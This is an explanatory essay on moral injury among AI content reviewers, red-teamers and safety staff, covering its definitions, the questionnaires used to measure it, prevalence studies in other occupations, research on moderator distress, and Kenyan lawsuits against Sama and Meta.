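# Moral injury among AI safety staff, red-teamers and content reviewers, and its effects on oversight

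## What moral injury is, and which AI workers may face it

Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of trust and meaning after a serious violation of a person's moral beliefs, whether by that person or by someone else. The term comes from psychiatric work with American veterans of the Vietnam War, and researchers have since extended it to nurses, doctors, police officers and refugees. A few have begun to apply it to people who work on artificial intelligence. Three groups may face it: content reviewers, who read and label harmful material; red-teamers, who deliberately try to make an AI system behave badly so that someone can fix the fault; and safety staff, who study and judge the risks of the products made by the AI companies that employ them.

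Much of the oversight of AI depends on safety staff, red-teamers and content reviewers, who find dangers, report them and try to get someone to act. So it matters whether the work harms them, and whether that harm makes them worse at the job or drives them out of it.

### Betrayal and transgression

The older account of moral injury is about betrayal. In *Moral Injury*, Jonathan Shay (2014), a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston for twenty years, draws his definition partly from their stories and partly from Homer's *Iliad*. By his definition, moral injury occurs only when the stakes are high and a leader with a legitimate claim to authority betrays "what's right". His model case is Achilles, whose commander, Agamemnon, publicly takes away the captive woman Achilles had received as a prize of honour. Shay considers this a public matter because everyone under a leader's power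 is constantly watching whether the leader deserves trust.

In *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009) moved the focus to what soldiers themselves have done. They defined a potentially morally injurious event as doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about something that transgresses deeply held moral beliefs. Such an event is only potentially injurious because it may haunt one person and leave another unharmed.

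Shay retells a story that shows how the definitions differ. At Fallujah, a Marine sniper found an enemy sniper in his scope and saw a baby strapped to the man's chest. The enemy sniper had already hit several Marines, and the Marine believed the rules of engagement allowed him to fire. He took the shot. He has no moral injury under the older definition, because no superior betrayed him, but he may well have one under the newer definition.

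Shay thinks the two accounts complement each other and that one event can fit both, as when a Marine obeys an order to leave a wounded friend behind. But the accounts disagree about physical reactions. In the research that Litz and colleagues reviewed, exposure to atrocities was not associated with hyperarousal, the jumpiness and constant alertness of someone in danger. Shay, however, saw patients whose bodies reacted to betrayal by their leaders as if to a physical attack. The two accounts could both be right if they describe different injuries. Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, has since acknowledged that the 2009 paper dealt only with the aftermath of people's own transgressions. After about 150 interviews with service members and veterans in five countries, he and his collaborators now distinguish a shame-related injury, which follows one's own acts, from a trust-violation injury, which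 follows other people's.

### From event to injury

The 2009 paper also describes a sequence that starts with an act that sharply contradicts what a person expects of themselves or of others. The person has to notice the contradiction, which may happen only later, after returning to civilian life. Litz and colleagues give great weight to the next step, which is how the person explains what happened. A soldier who thinks "I did that in one terrible week, in a war" has a specific, external and temporary explanation, so he can go on believing that he is a decent man who did a bad thing. If he instead thinks "I did that because of what I am", he has a permanent explanation that covers his whole character.

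Guilt about an act pushes people to make amends or talk to their peers, whereas shame about oneself pushes them to hide. Hiding sustains the shame, because someone who conceals what they did never hears from a friend or a commander that they are still acceptable. Their belief that they are beyond forgiveness goes unchallenged and grows stronger over time.

Moral injury develops differently when someone else did the wrong. Litz describes anger, blame and a loss of faith in humanity. Shay describes a lasting expectation that other people will harm, exploit and humiliate, which leads a person to strike first, withdraw or deceive. Any of these would be harmful in a workplace that relies on staff to report problems to management.

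The middle of the sequence has some support. In data on 1,248 male Vietnam veterans that Litz and colleagues cite, guilt partly accounted for the link between atrocities and later post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and for the link with depression. But they offered the full sequence as a working model, and Litz now thinks that knowledge has advanced very little since. He counted 2,569 publications with "moral injury" in the title between 2009 and October 2024, of which only 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies. For AI workers, the sequence is only a reasonable guess.

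### Moral injury and its neighbours

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. Ana reviews users' conversations with a chatbot that software has flagged as possibly dangerous. One morning she opens one in which a man describes how he plans to attack his ex-wife.

Suppose Ana is behind on her quota, marks the conversation as fiction and moves on. A month later she learns from the news that the attack happened. Six months later she has a shame-related moral injury. She still thinks of herself as the person who let it happen, has told nobody, and has stopped seeing her friends. Suppose instead that she reports the man, her manager assures her that the police know, and she later discovers that nobody called them. If this injures her, the injury will look more like anger and distrust, and the event fits the older definition of moral injury exactly.

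In another version, Ana wants to call the police but a company rule forbids it. The strain she feels is moral distress, a term the philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced in 1984 for nurses who knew what was right but whose hospitals prevented them from doing it. If the company changes the rule and the feeling fades, she was never morally injured. If the feeling is still there a year later, experts disagree about whether it counts as moral injury. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes moral injury from moral distress only by its persistence. The paper also applies "moral distress" to much more than blocked action, which makes the term less useful in a workplace because it no longer identifies a constraint. Litz also requires impairment. He describes a continuum from fleeting moral frustration through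 moral distress to a rare injury that seriously disrupts a person's life, so many upset workers would not count as injured by his standard.

Or suppose the man finds out who reported him and attacks Ana outside her home. Afterwards she has nightmares, jumps at footsteps and avoids her own street, though she knows she did the right thing. She has PTSD, which centres on fear after a threat. According to VanderWeele and colleagues, only PTSD requires that the person keeps re-experiencing the event and avoids reminders of it, and only moral injury requires that the experience bear on right and wrong.

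If nobody ever threatens Ana, but months of reading victims' accounts give her the same nightmares, her condition is usually called secondary traumatic stress. The line between this and PTSD is blurry, because the criteria for PTSD also cover repeated exposure to distressing details at work. If the flagged conversations are mostly insults and spam, and she is exhausted, cynical and less effective because they never end, she has burnout, which can happen without anyone doing anything wrong.

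The same event can cause both PTSD and moral injury, or one can lead to the other, and researchers still disagree about whether moral injury is a separate condition. VanderWeele and colleagues argue that it is, partly because a therapy that exposes patients to their memories will not help them much if it leaves guilt or betrayal untouched. That sounds right, but Litz points out that no trial has yet used moral injury as its outcome, which greatly weakens the argument. Litz believes the condition is distinct, but he concedes that the existing studies, even taken at face value, show only general distress after a certain kind of stressor. The research is therefore not precise enough to establish that an AI worker has moral injury rather than burnout.

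### The change to the psychiatric manual

In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association published a change to the DSM-5-TR, the manual American clinicians use to classify mental disorders. The category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" became "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". VanderWeele and Wortham, whose collaborators worked with the Association on the change, write in *The Importance of Recognizing Moral Trauma in Clinical Care* (2025) that it was approved in December 2024. Under the new wording, moral problems include experiences that "disrupt one's understanding of right and wrong" or one's sense that oneself, other people or institutions are good.

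The category that includes moral injury sits in a chapter on "Other Conditions That May Be a Focus of Clinical Attention", alongside housing and relationship problems. According to the American Psychiatric Association, a clinician may record such a problem because it is the reason for the visit, or because it affects a mental disorder that the patient also has. Recording it does not diagnose a disorder, although the title of Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *‘Moral injury’ officially recognized as mental health condition* can suggest a new diagnosis. *Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem* (Mattson, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2025) takes the category to cover moral dilemmas and moral distress as well.

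There are also substantive reasons not to classify moral injury as a disorder. In *Moral Injury* (2026), a discussion from the psychiatric consultation service at Massachusetts General Hospital, clinicians argue that guilt after a real wrong can be accurate, the sign of a working conscience in a bad environment. Treating it as distorted thinking may dismiss what the patient has correctly understood. If Ana feels guilty because her quota made her careless, her guilt is also evidence about the quota. VanderWeele and colleagues tentatively suggest a "moral injury disorder" for cases so severe that people cannot function, but say it would need considerable further research before it could become a diagnosis. Litz sees no need for one. Irritable bowel syndrome is not a mental disease either, but doctors still study and treat it.

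### The three groups of workers

Much of what follows about reviewers and red-teamers comes from one study, *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. It recruited them through technology companies, the outside vendors that staff this work, and referrals. Four of its five authors work at Microsoft Research. About 78% of those surveyed were full-time employees and 21% were full-time contractors, but these shares cannot be generalized to the whole workforce because the sample was recruited partly by referral. The study also left out unpaid volunteers. More than a third of respondents did more than one kind of work, and four of the nine red-teamers also moderated content and labelled data.

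Content reviewers work for technology companies, for their vendors, or as crowdworkers who pick up small paid tasks online. They check text, images, audio and video against a policy, or sort them into categories that engineers then use to train a model. In Zhang and colleagues' whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content, and 45% spent more than four hours a day at it without a break. Reviewers have real power over the item on screen but very little over anything else. Other people usually write the guidelines, and many respondents felt pressure to work long hours because their employers measured time worked or volume reviewed. The morally injurious event reviewers are most likely to experience is witnessing, followed closely by failing to prevent, because they see cruelty that they cannot stop and that has often already happened. Oversight depends on their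 judgement being accurate and steady, because they are often the first to see how someone is misusing a system, and a model trained on their labels will learn their mistakes.

Red-teamers may be full-time staff, contractors, crowdworkers or volunteers. They write prompts meant to draw out harmful output, read the responses and record what worked. The nine in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, in stretches of about an hour and a half, which was less exposure than the sample as a whole. Unlike the other workers, they elicit the harmful content themselves. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the "antagonistic imagination" that the job demands and links it to moral injury. Zhang and colleagues found that the better workers were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harm. Moral injury in this group is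 therefore likely to come from the worker's own acts, which in the 2009 account lead towards guilt and shame. Red-teamers choose how to attack a system, but somebody else normally decides whether to fix the fault or delay the release. Oversight depends on their imagination and candour, and a lapse in either is hard to catch, because a red-teamer who avoids the ugliest line of attack still leaves a report that looks complete.

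The evidence of moral injury in these two groups is suggestive but thin. Zhang and colleagues used the term "moral injury" for themes in what workers told them. They did not use a moral injury scale, and their fixed survey questions about symptoms covered only sleep, nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts, so we can't tell how many respondents would meet a strict definition. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* does not add a second finding, because the study of content workers it cites on moral injury appears to be the same one.

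The study's categories don't include safety staff, so the argument about them here is entirely inference. AI companies generally employ them directly. They might spend a day designing a test for dangerous abilities, reading its results, drafting a risk assessment and arguing in a meeting about whether a model is ready. They have more influence than reviewers or most red-teamers because their job includes advising the people who decide, and some have a formal say. But executives can usually overrule them. This suggests that the morally injurious events they are most likely to face are failing to prevent harm and being betrayed, as when a company releases a product over their objections or breaks a promise about safety (a form of what psychologists call institutional betrayal). Some may also come to believe that their own research contributes to something dangerous. Oversight depends on them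 to take what reviewers and red-teamers find to someone who can stop a release, and to raise it again if the first answer is no.

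## How moral injury is measured, and what studies of other occupations found

Researchers measure moral injury almost entirely with self-report questionnaires. Clinicians have a standard interview for grading PTSD but none for moral injury. Any estimate of how many nurses or veterans have moral injury therefore depends on the questionnaire, and above all on whether it covers what happened to them or how they are now.

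### Three questionnaires

*Psychometric Evaluation of the Moral Injury Events Scale* (Nash, Marino Carper and colleagues, 2013) introduced the oldest of the three main questionnaires, which was built for Marines returning from Iraq and Afghanistan. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 6 (strong agreement), and the researcher adds up the ratings. Six of the statements form three pairs. The first statement in each pair is that the respondent saw something morally wrong, acted against their own values, or failed to do something they should have done, and the second is that this troubled them. The last three are about feeling betrayed by leaders, by fellow service members and by people outside the military.

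The total therefore mixes exposure with reaction. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical chatbot reviewer who marked a real threat as fiction, has since come to terms with it. On a version reworded for civilians, she agrees strongly with the three statements about events and disagrees strongly with the other six, so she scores 24 out of 54. Her colleague Ben has seen and done nothing wrong but feels betrayed by his managers, his co-workers and the company's clients. He agrees strongly with the three betrayal statements and disagrees strongly with the rest, so he also scores 24.

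Separate subtotals for transgression and betrayal would distinguish Ana from Ben, but the transgression subtotal would still combine events with distress, which are different things. The Marines in Nash and colleagues' study gave an average rating of 3.22 to having witnessed wrongs and only 2.08 to being troubled by them. But events and distress are hard to separate statistically. In *Examining the Factor Structure of the Moral Injury Events Scale*, a study of veterans, removing the event statements made little difference to how well the model fitted.

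The Moral Injury Outcome Scale (MIOS) is meant to measure the effects of morally injurious events. Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*, developed it from the interviews they had used to distinguish shame-related from trust-violation injury, and left out anything that only matched the standard symptoms of PTSD or depression. Respondents first report whether they did or failed to do something against their moral code, saw someone else do so, or were directly affected by someone else's conduct. Then, with the worst event in mind, they rate 14 statements about the past month from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 56. Seven statements concern shame, such as no longer believing oneself a good person, and seven concern lost trust, such as having no faith left in humanity. Further questions cover how much the experience interferes with work, relationships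 and daily life.

The Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS) also covers exposure and symptoms and scores them separately. According to a guide from the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies, *Moral Injury and Distress Scale (MIDS)* (2024), it is suitable for any population. Respondents first answer six questions about whether they did, failed to do or witnessed something that violated their values, and how much it bothers them. Anyone who reports an event then describes it and rates 18 reactions over the past month from 0 to 4, such as dwelling on what more they could have done or avoiding support because others would not understand. A total of 27 or more out of 72 counts as probable moral injury.

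On this questionnaire, Ana gives the highest rating to having failed to do something she should have done. She rates five of the 18 reactions as "a little bit" true and the rest as not true at all. Her symptom score is 5, so by this measure she has no moral injury despite a serious exposure.

The thresholds are the weakest part of these instruments. Because no accepted test for moral injury exists, the MIDS developers chose the score that best identified people with severe guilt, poor functioning, or symptoms of PTSD or depression. For the MIOS, Litz, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans*, set thresholds on purely statistical grounds. They count scores of 31 or more as moral injury, because these are at least one and a half standard deviations above the average, and scores of 26 to 30 as moral distress. In any bell-shaped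 distribution, about 7% of the reference group will score above such a moral injury threshold, however well or ill they are. People above it did report far worse functioning than people below it, so the threshold has some meaning, but the exact cutoff of 31 is a convention.

Other researchers use different cut-offs. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, cites an Australian threshold of 37 for the same questionnaire but advises caution in using it. A different scale, made for health workers, has a cut-off of 42 in the Czech version that Vlckova, Janouskova and Bankovska-Motlova (2025) tested in *Psychometric properties of the Czech moral injury symptom scale*. The German version has a cut-off of 28.5. According to the figures in *Moral distress and moral injury among nurses in German acute inpatient care*, that cut-off wrongly flags 37%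 of people without a clinically relevant injury.

### The American survey

Several of the best papers on how common moral injury is use data from one survey, conducted from July to September 2021. It covered 401 combat veterans, 431 health workers and 400 first responders, mostly police and corrections officers, fire crews and ambulance staff. The polling company Ipsos invited about 2,000 eligible people from a standing panel that represents American households, and 67% completed the questionnaire. Researchers weighted the answers to match the national make-up of each group. Most earlier studies of health workers and first responders recruited whoever was easy to reach, which risks attracting the people with the most to say.

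In *The Moral Injury and Distress Scale* (2024), 75.0% of respondents initially reported at least one potentially morally injurious event. Two researchers then read the 924 accounts people had written of their worst event and rejected 279 that were too vague or described something else, such as a personal goal not achieved. After this check and weighting, the figure was 47.3%, according to *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (Griffin, Warner and colleagues, 2026). A good part of the exposure reported in studies that use only tick-boxes may therefore be ordinary regret.

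Only 6.0% screened positive for moral injury, or roughly one in eight of those exposed. In *Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples of combat veterans*, Maguen, Griffin and colleagues (2025) found rates of 6.5% for combat veterans, 7.3% for health workers and 4.1% for first responders. Ana's result is typical. Among the 645 people whose events passed the check, Griffin and colleagues placed 74.7% in a group with minimal symptoms and an average score of 4.9. Another 20.2% had moderate symptoms and 5.1% had severe ones. A single survey can't show how many people in the minimal-symptom group were never hurt and how many had recovered.

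Griffin, Maguen and colleagues (2025), in *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, used the same data to study suicide. Of the people who screened positive for moral injury, 65.8% had had suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks and 40.5% had attempted suicide at some point in their lives, compared with 8.8% and 5.4% of the others. Because PTSD and depression could account for much of these differences, the researchers adjusted for both, as well as for age, gender, ethnicity and occupation. After adjustment, people who screened positive still had 3.38 times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts and 6.20 times the odds of a past attempt.

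Those are large associations, but they rest on only about 70 people who screened positive, and the margin of error for past attempts runs from 2.87 to 13.40. Depression and PTSD were more strongly linked than moral injury to recent suicidal thoughts. Respondents reported suicide attempts from any time in their lives but symptoms only from the past month, so an attempt may have come decades before the event that troubles them now. The researchers accept that a past attempt might make later moral injury more likely, rather than the other way round.

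Litz, Walker and colleagues found a similar prevalence with the MIOS. Of 3,002 veterans surveyed in November 2023, 44.7% reported an event and 5.9% scored above the threshold for moral injury. The similarity is less informative than it may seem, because both surveys used the same Ipsos panel and the veterans' rate would have been lower with the Australian threshold of 37.

### Health workers, animal carers and emergency crews

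Reported figures for health workers are much higher. *Moral injury in healthcare workers* (Croak, Lamb and colleagues, 2026), a literature review, cites an international meta-analysis that put the prevalence of moral injury during the COVID-19 pandemic at 45%. It also cites a British figure of 28% for health workers who experienced potentially morally injurious events in the pandemic's first year. Neither figure is comparable to the 7.3% from the American survey, because quantitative studies of health workers have typically used exposure scales such as the Moral Injury Events Scale. The 45% is therefore largely the share of workers who reported such events.

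The review is more useful on causes. Health workers who lacked protective equipment, had been moved to unfamiliar duties or had lost a colleague to COVID-19 were at higher risk. So were those with little control over their work and those in organisations that put targets ahead of ethical values. Risk was lower among staff who had support from leaders and in workplaces where staff could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Outside the pandemic, nurses in psychiatric wards described the physical restraint of patients as morally distressing. Black, Latino and mixed-ethnicity staff in the United States were at greater risk when they saw colleagues treat patients of colour with prejudice and faced discrimination themselves.

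*Moral injury in animal care workers* (McNally, 2026) may be the study most relevant to AI workers. McNally gave the MIOS to 291 people in rescue, shelter, veterinary and similar work in the summer of 2024. Like content reviewers, many see suffering they cannot stop, and like red-teamers, some must do things they find repugnant, such as killing healthy animals. Of the 291 participants, 83.5% reported a potentially morally injurious event. Among those who completed the symptom questions, 17.4% scored above the cutoff for moral injury, about three times the rate among veterans.

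These figures don't show that shelters are worse than war. McNally recruited through social media and professional networks, and people in distress may have been more willing to answer a long survey about it. The fair comparison for the 83.5% is the 75.0% from the American survey before anyone checked the accounts. The threshold also comes from veterans, and nobody has established a normal score for people who work with animals.

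Comparisons within the sample are less exposed to these problems. Among workers who had reported an event, 31.8% of those who said they had done wrong or failed to act themselves scored above the cutoff, compared with 12.0% of the rest. Witnessing wrongs was much more common, but neither that nor being affected by other people's wrongs had a significant link to injury. McNally notes that Litz and colleagues also found higher odds of injury after veterans' own acts. This pattern fits the theory well, but causation could also run the other way, because someone who is already ashamed or depressed may be quicker to describe what happened as their own fault.

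McNally also found that higher shame scores were associated with more difficulty in daily functioning, while scores for lost trust had almost no relation to it. Shelter workers who feel betrayed may therefore be angry but still able to do their daily tasks.

Researchers have studied moral injury relatively little in the emergency services. Meeker, Ziemann and Barton (2026), in *Drivers, processes, and outcomes related to burnout and moral injury*, searched two decades of research on American public safety workers. Of the 43 studies they included, 40 were about burnout and only three examined moral injury, one of which was based on interviews with 36 people. The count somewhat understates the research on moral injury, since they left out studies of police alone and studies that only measured prevalence, and their search ended in April 2024. Across all 43 studies, researchers looked more often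 at individual traits such as age and gender than at the organisation's practices, which an employer could change.

### Objections to the concept

One criticism is that moral injury is just PTSD or depression under another name. The overlap is large. In the severe group that Griffin, Warner and colleagues identified, 84.8% also screened positive for PTSD and 75.8% for depression. But the threshold for that group was chosen partly for its ability to detect PTSD and depression, so it was bound to find people who have them. The researchers stress that ordinary screening would have missed the 9.1% who had neither, but that is three people in a group of 33. According to the ISTSS guide, MIDS scores correlate with PTSD scores at 0.67, almost as strongly as with the same people's MIDS scores two weeks later (0.68).

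Defenders can reply that overlap is expected if the same event can frighten a person and violate their conscience. They can also point to the suicide findings, which held after adjustment for both conditions. That is decent evidence that the questionnaire measures something extra, though it could be severity that the other questionnaires miss. Litz, Plouffe and colleagues criticize the field's "rhetorical fuzziness", but when they published their scale, they had not yet tested whether it measures something separate from related conditions.

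McNally gave the symptom questions to everyone, including people who reported no morally injurious event, and three of those people scored above the cutoff for moral injury. She suspects that the categories of event are incomplete, or that people in morally difficult workplaces are harmed without being able to name an incident. Another possibility is that the scale detects misery in general rather than moral injury, and three people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

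The second objection is that nearly all of these studies are cross-sectional. They question people only once, so they cannot show what came first. For example, Croak and colleagues report that several cross-sectional studies linked resilience to less moral injury, but when two research teams followed health workers over three to six months, resilience had no effect. Perhaps people who are not suffering just describe themselves as resilient. One follow-up study did find that health workers in less supportive workplaces had higher scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale three months later. But in another, people with a previous diagnosis of depression went on to report more moral injury, so depression and moral injury probably influence each other.

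The third objection is that a questionnaire may count a political disagreement as a symptom. Someone who loses an argument about policy may feel betrayed by their leaders and agree strongly with a statement saying so. British health workers during the pandemic show how this could happen. Some thought the government was playing down the danger and others thought lockdowns were excessive, so they could not all have been right about the policy. Those who distrusted the government reported more moral distress.

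After some Marines took the term "moral injury" as an insult, Nash and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their scale "does not index wrongdoing in any form". It measures a conflict between what people remember and what they believe, regardless of who is correct. That seems the right reply, but it means that a high score is no evidence that the employer did anything wrong. The later questionnaires tie symptoms to a particular event, and the MIOS also covers impairment, so disagreement alone should not produce a high score. There is also a risk that an employer will treat moral injury as a medical matter and send an employee to a counsellor instead of answering the complaint. Croak and colleagues argue that prevention should be the organisation's job, partly because many of the known personal risk factors, such as sex, cannot be changed.

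### What carries over to AI workers

The same pattern probably holds among reviewers, red-teamers and safety staff. Many more people are likely to have been exposed than injured, and those who blame themselves are likely to be at greater risk than those who only watched. Red-teamers, who produce the harmful material, and reviewers who believe they let something through are therefore a particular concern. Supportive managers and some control over the work are also likely to help, since these findings come from ordinary employment rather than combat.

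The 6% and 17% rates don't apply to AI workers, who were in none of these samples and who differ from soldiers and nurses in age, employment and how often they are in physical danger. The thresholds don't apply either until someone tests them on AI workers.

The questionnaires themselves are easier to use in other occupations. *Validation of the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in acute care nurses* tested the MIOS on hospital nurses, and *Exploring the association between moral injury and posttraumatic stress symptoms* used it with Canadian public safety personnel. But the questionnaires fit some AI work badly. Both newer scales depend on a worst event, and a reviewer who has judged hundreds of items a day for a year may not have one. A safety researcher may be distressed about a harm that has not happened and might never happen. The MIDS opens by asking about doing, failing to act and witnessing,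 but not separately about being betrayed. A safety employee whose company broke a promise to them might answer "not at all" to all of these questions and would then get a symptom score of zero. The MIOS is the better choice for that group.

There may be no published study that uses a validated moral injury scale on AI workers. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but did not use one. McNally described the animal care study, published in June 2026, as the first known use of the MIOS thresholds with people who are not veterans. There are enough content reviewers for a proper survey, if the vendors that employ them would allow it. Safety staff are harder to survey. At the American survey's rate, a team of fifty would include three injured people, which is too small a group to analyse, and a manager could guess who they are.

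## Reviewing and labelling harmful content

Researchers have surveyed content reviewers several times about distress, but apparently never about moral injury. Most of the surveys cover content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on a platform. Many moderators are clearly distressed, but the cause is much less certain. It matters because a reviewer can do everything right and still have nightmares about the content.

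### How a reviewer handles one item

Suppose Ana leaves the chatbot company and becomes a moderator for a video platform. A user reports, or software flags, a clip of a man beating a boy of about six. A user could scroll past it, but Ana has to watch to the end and work out exactly where it breaks the rules. Malgwi describes this requirement in *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, drawing on her own time as a Facebook moderator.

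Ana's platform removes clips that celebrate child abuse but allows clips that expose it. The person who posted this clip asks in the caption whether anyone recognises the man, so she leaves it up. She has very little time to decide. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators typically have 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes make thousands of decisions in a shift. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026), which examines Kenyan court records, reports that moderators in Nairobi at first had 70 seconds, and later only 50, to read an item, find any violation, decide and apply the labels.

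Ana's employer scores her work. Software times each decision, and a second reviewer typically checks a sample of them against the policy. She scores well for leaving the clip up even if she thinks the policy is wrong, and would lose marks for removing it on grounds of conscience. More clips keep arriving, and she will probably never learn who the boy was or whether anybody helped him.

### Shock and moral conflict

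The clip might hurt Ana because the images keep coming back to her. It might also hurt her because she left it up and moved on even though a child could still be in danger. The first harm comes from the shock of the material and the second from moral conflict, and either can occur alone.

Suppose the rule had required Ana to remove the clip, and a note on the file showed that police had already arrested the man. Most of the moral conflict disappears, but she has still watched a child being beaten. Now suppose the next item is a line of text saying that the people of a nearby town are rats and somebody should clear them out. The rule allows it because it contains no explicit threat. Reading it is unlikely to give her nightmares, but if a mob attacks the town a week later, she may believe for years that she helped cause the attack by leaving the text up.

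Real moderators may face stakes like these. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes a lawsuit whose petitioners argue that Facebook fuelled ethnic violence in Ethiopia's civil war by amplifying hateful posts, then moderating them too slowly or not at all. The courts have not yet ruled on this claim. A moderator who believes it could feel complicit, or feel that the company betrayed its users and staff.

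Reviewers who enforce a rule they think is wrong can also end up deleting material that should stay up, such as a victim's evidence of a massacre. Sometimes the rule is fine, but the reviewer has no way to help the person on the screen. If reviewers resemble McNally's animal care workers, those who regret a decision are most at risk of moral injury, and they may not be the ones who have seen the worst material.

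Clinical descriptions of moderators mostly concern shock. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona who developed PTSD after five years of moderating material that included sexual assault and paedophilia. She had daily panic attacks, intrusive images and vivid nightmares. She feared intensely for her son's safety and avoided contact with him. She also distrusted her surroundings, which might look like the lost trust of moral injury on a questionnaire, but the published summary mentions no guilt or betrayal. Her doctors call the case secondary trauma. Malgwi, who has training in clinical psychology, likewise describes the vigilance, numbness and intrusive thoughts she saw in her colleagues as "vicarious trauma".

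Some material would make the causes very hard to separate. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a Nairobi moderator, given the pseudonym Wabe, who saw his friends' faces in the material within a few weeks of starting. Anyone in that position would have to deal with both the images and the knowledge that they could do nothing.

### What the surveys found

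Few scientists have studied this workforce. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies that tried to measure or improve reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement on what to measure. The most useful figures come from Ruth Spence, Jeffrey DeMarco and their colleagues at Middlesex University in London.

Their first survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, was anonymous and online. Of the 213 people who started it, 188 completed the main questionnaire and 167 reached the end. Later papers therefore report different sample sizes. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, which is about red-teamers, uses 188, while others use 167.

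The main questionnaire, the CORE-10, has ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to self over the past week, and is scored from 0 to 40. Of the moderators who completed it, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range and 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level that clinicians associate with depression. On a separate scale, 27.4% had low wellbeing. These rates may be too high, because traumatised people had more reason to answer and the researchers could not check that all respondents were moderators.

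The 2025 replication has a much better sample. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company that serves the entertainment industry. These moderators were younger than the first group, mostly male and mostly in Asia. On the CORE-10, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range (the paper's abstract says "over a quarter") and 33.8% scored 13 or more. 28.8% had low wellbeing. For comparison, they cite a study in which 17.2% of students scored in the moderate-to-severe range.

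The rates of distress may be lower because the first survey attracted people in trouble, but this company may also be a better place to work than most. It gave researchers access, and it has a wellbeing service tailored to moderators. Of the 89 people who had moved there from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved. Only 28.7% of its moderators saw distressing content every day, and 44% saw it less than once a month or never, so the sample doesn't represent people who watch killings all day.

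In both surveys, moderators with more frequent exposure reported more distress and secondary trauma, but not lower wellbeing. In the replication, those who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 higher than those who saw it less often or never. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but scores barely differed between the two less exposed groups, which looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise. Secondary trauma scores followed the same pattern.

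Causation is also uncertain. Spence and DeMarco asked moderators how often they saw content that they found distressing, and someone who is already depressed may find more content distressing. A moderator who sees a beaten child every day must also decide every day what to do about it, so frequent exposure could indicate shock, moral conflict or both.

The questionnaires cannot distinguish between these explanations. The CORE-10 measures general distress. The secondary trauma scale includes the statement that most people are not trustworthy, and someone whose manager had betrayed them might well agree with it. The question closest to measuring trust in the employer was whether moderators worried about the confidentiality of the company's wellbeing service. About 31% worried at least somewhat, and they were considerably more distressed than the rest. Distrust of the company may have worsened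 their distress, or people with serious symptoms may have had more to keep private.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 166 moderators in several countries, also starts from the idea that workload, team structure and support may affect mental health, as well as exposure to the material. That seems right, and it is a reason not to attribute all the harm to the material.

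### Labelling data for AI training

Reviewers also label data used to train AI models. They watch or read each item and mark what it contains, but often have nothing to take down. A moderator who removes a threat can think that someone is safer today, whereas a labeller's work may help people only much later, through a model the labeller might never use. Labelling could therefore give people less sense of purpose to offset what they see, though nobody appears to have tested this.

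The most detailed recent description of this work consists of allegations in a lawsuit. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former employees of Sama, an outsourcing company, have sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenya. One of them, codenamed MAE, says he classified, transcribed, segmented and labelled images, video and audio. The case concerns AI training work that included footage from Meta's smart glasses. According to MAE, everything on his screen on his first day was sexual, which was not in his job description. Some of the material allegedly showed children aged 13 to 18, and the glasses project allegedly included scenes of bombings, gunfights and strangling.

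MAE says that when he protested, the company gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. If his account is accurate, this is the part of it closest to moral injury in the older sense, because he raised a moral objection with the people in charge and they responded by demanding secrecy. Such an agreement could also make shame worse by forcing workers to hide their work even from their families.

MAE and Sama explain the end of the work differently. MAE says Sama made the workers redundant after news of the project leaked and the workers asked for the wrongs to stop. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 and attributed them to losing a contract it had tried to keep.

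### The Kenyan cases against Sama and Meta

The 30 workers' suit follows two earlier ones. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, over working conditions that he says included inadequate mental health support. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, he has been diagnosed with PTSD and severe depression, and lost his job soon after trying to form a union. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

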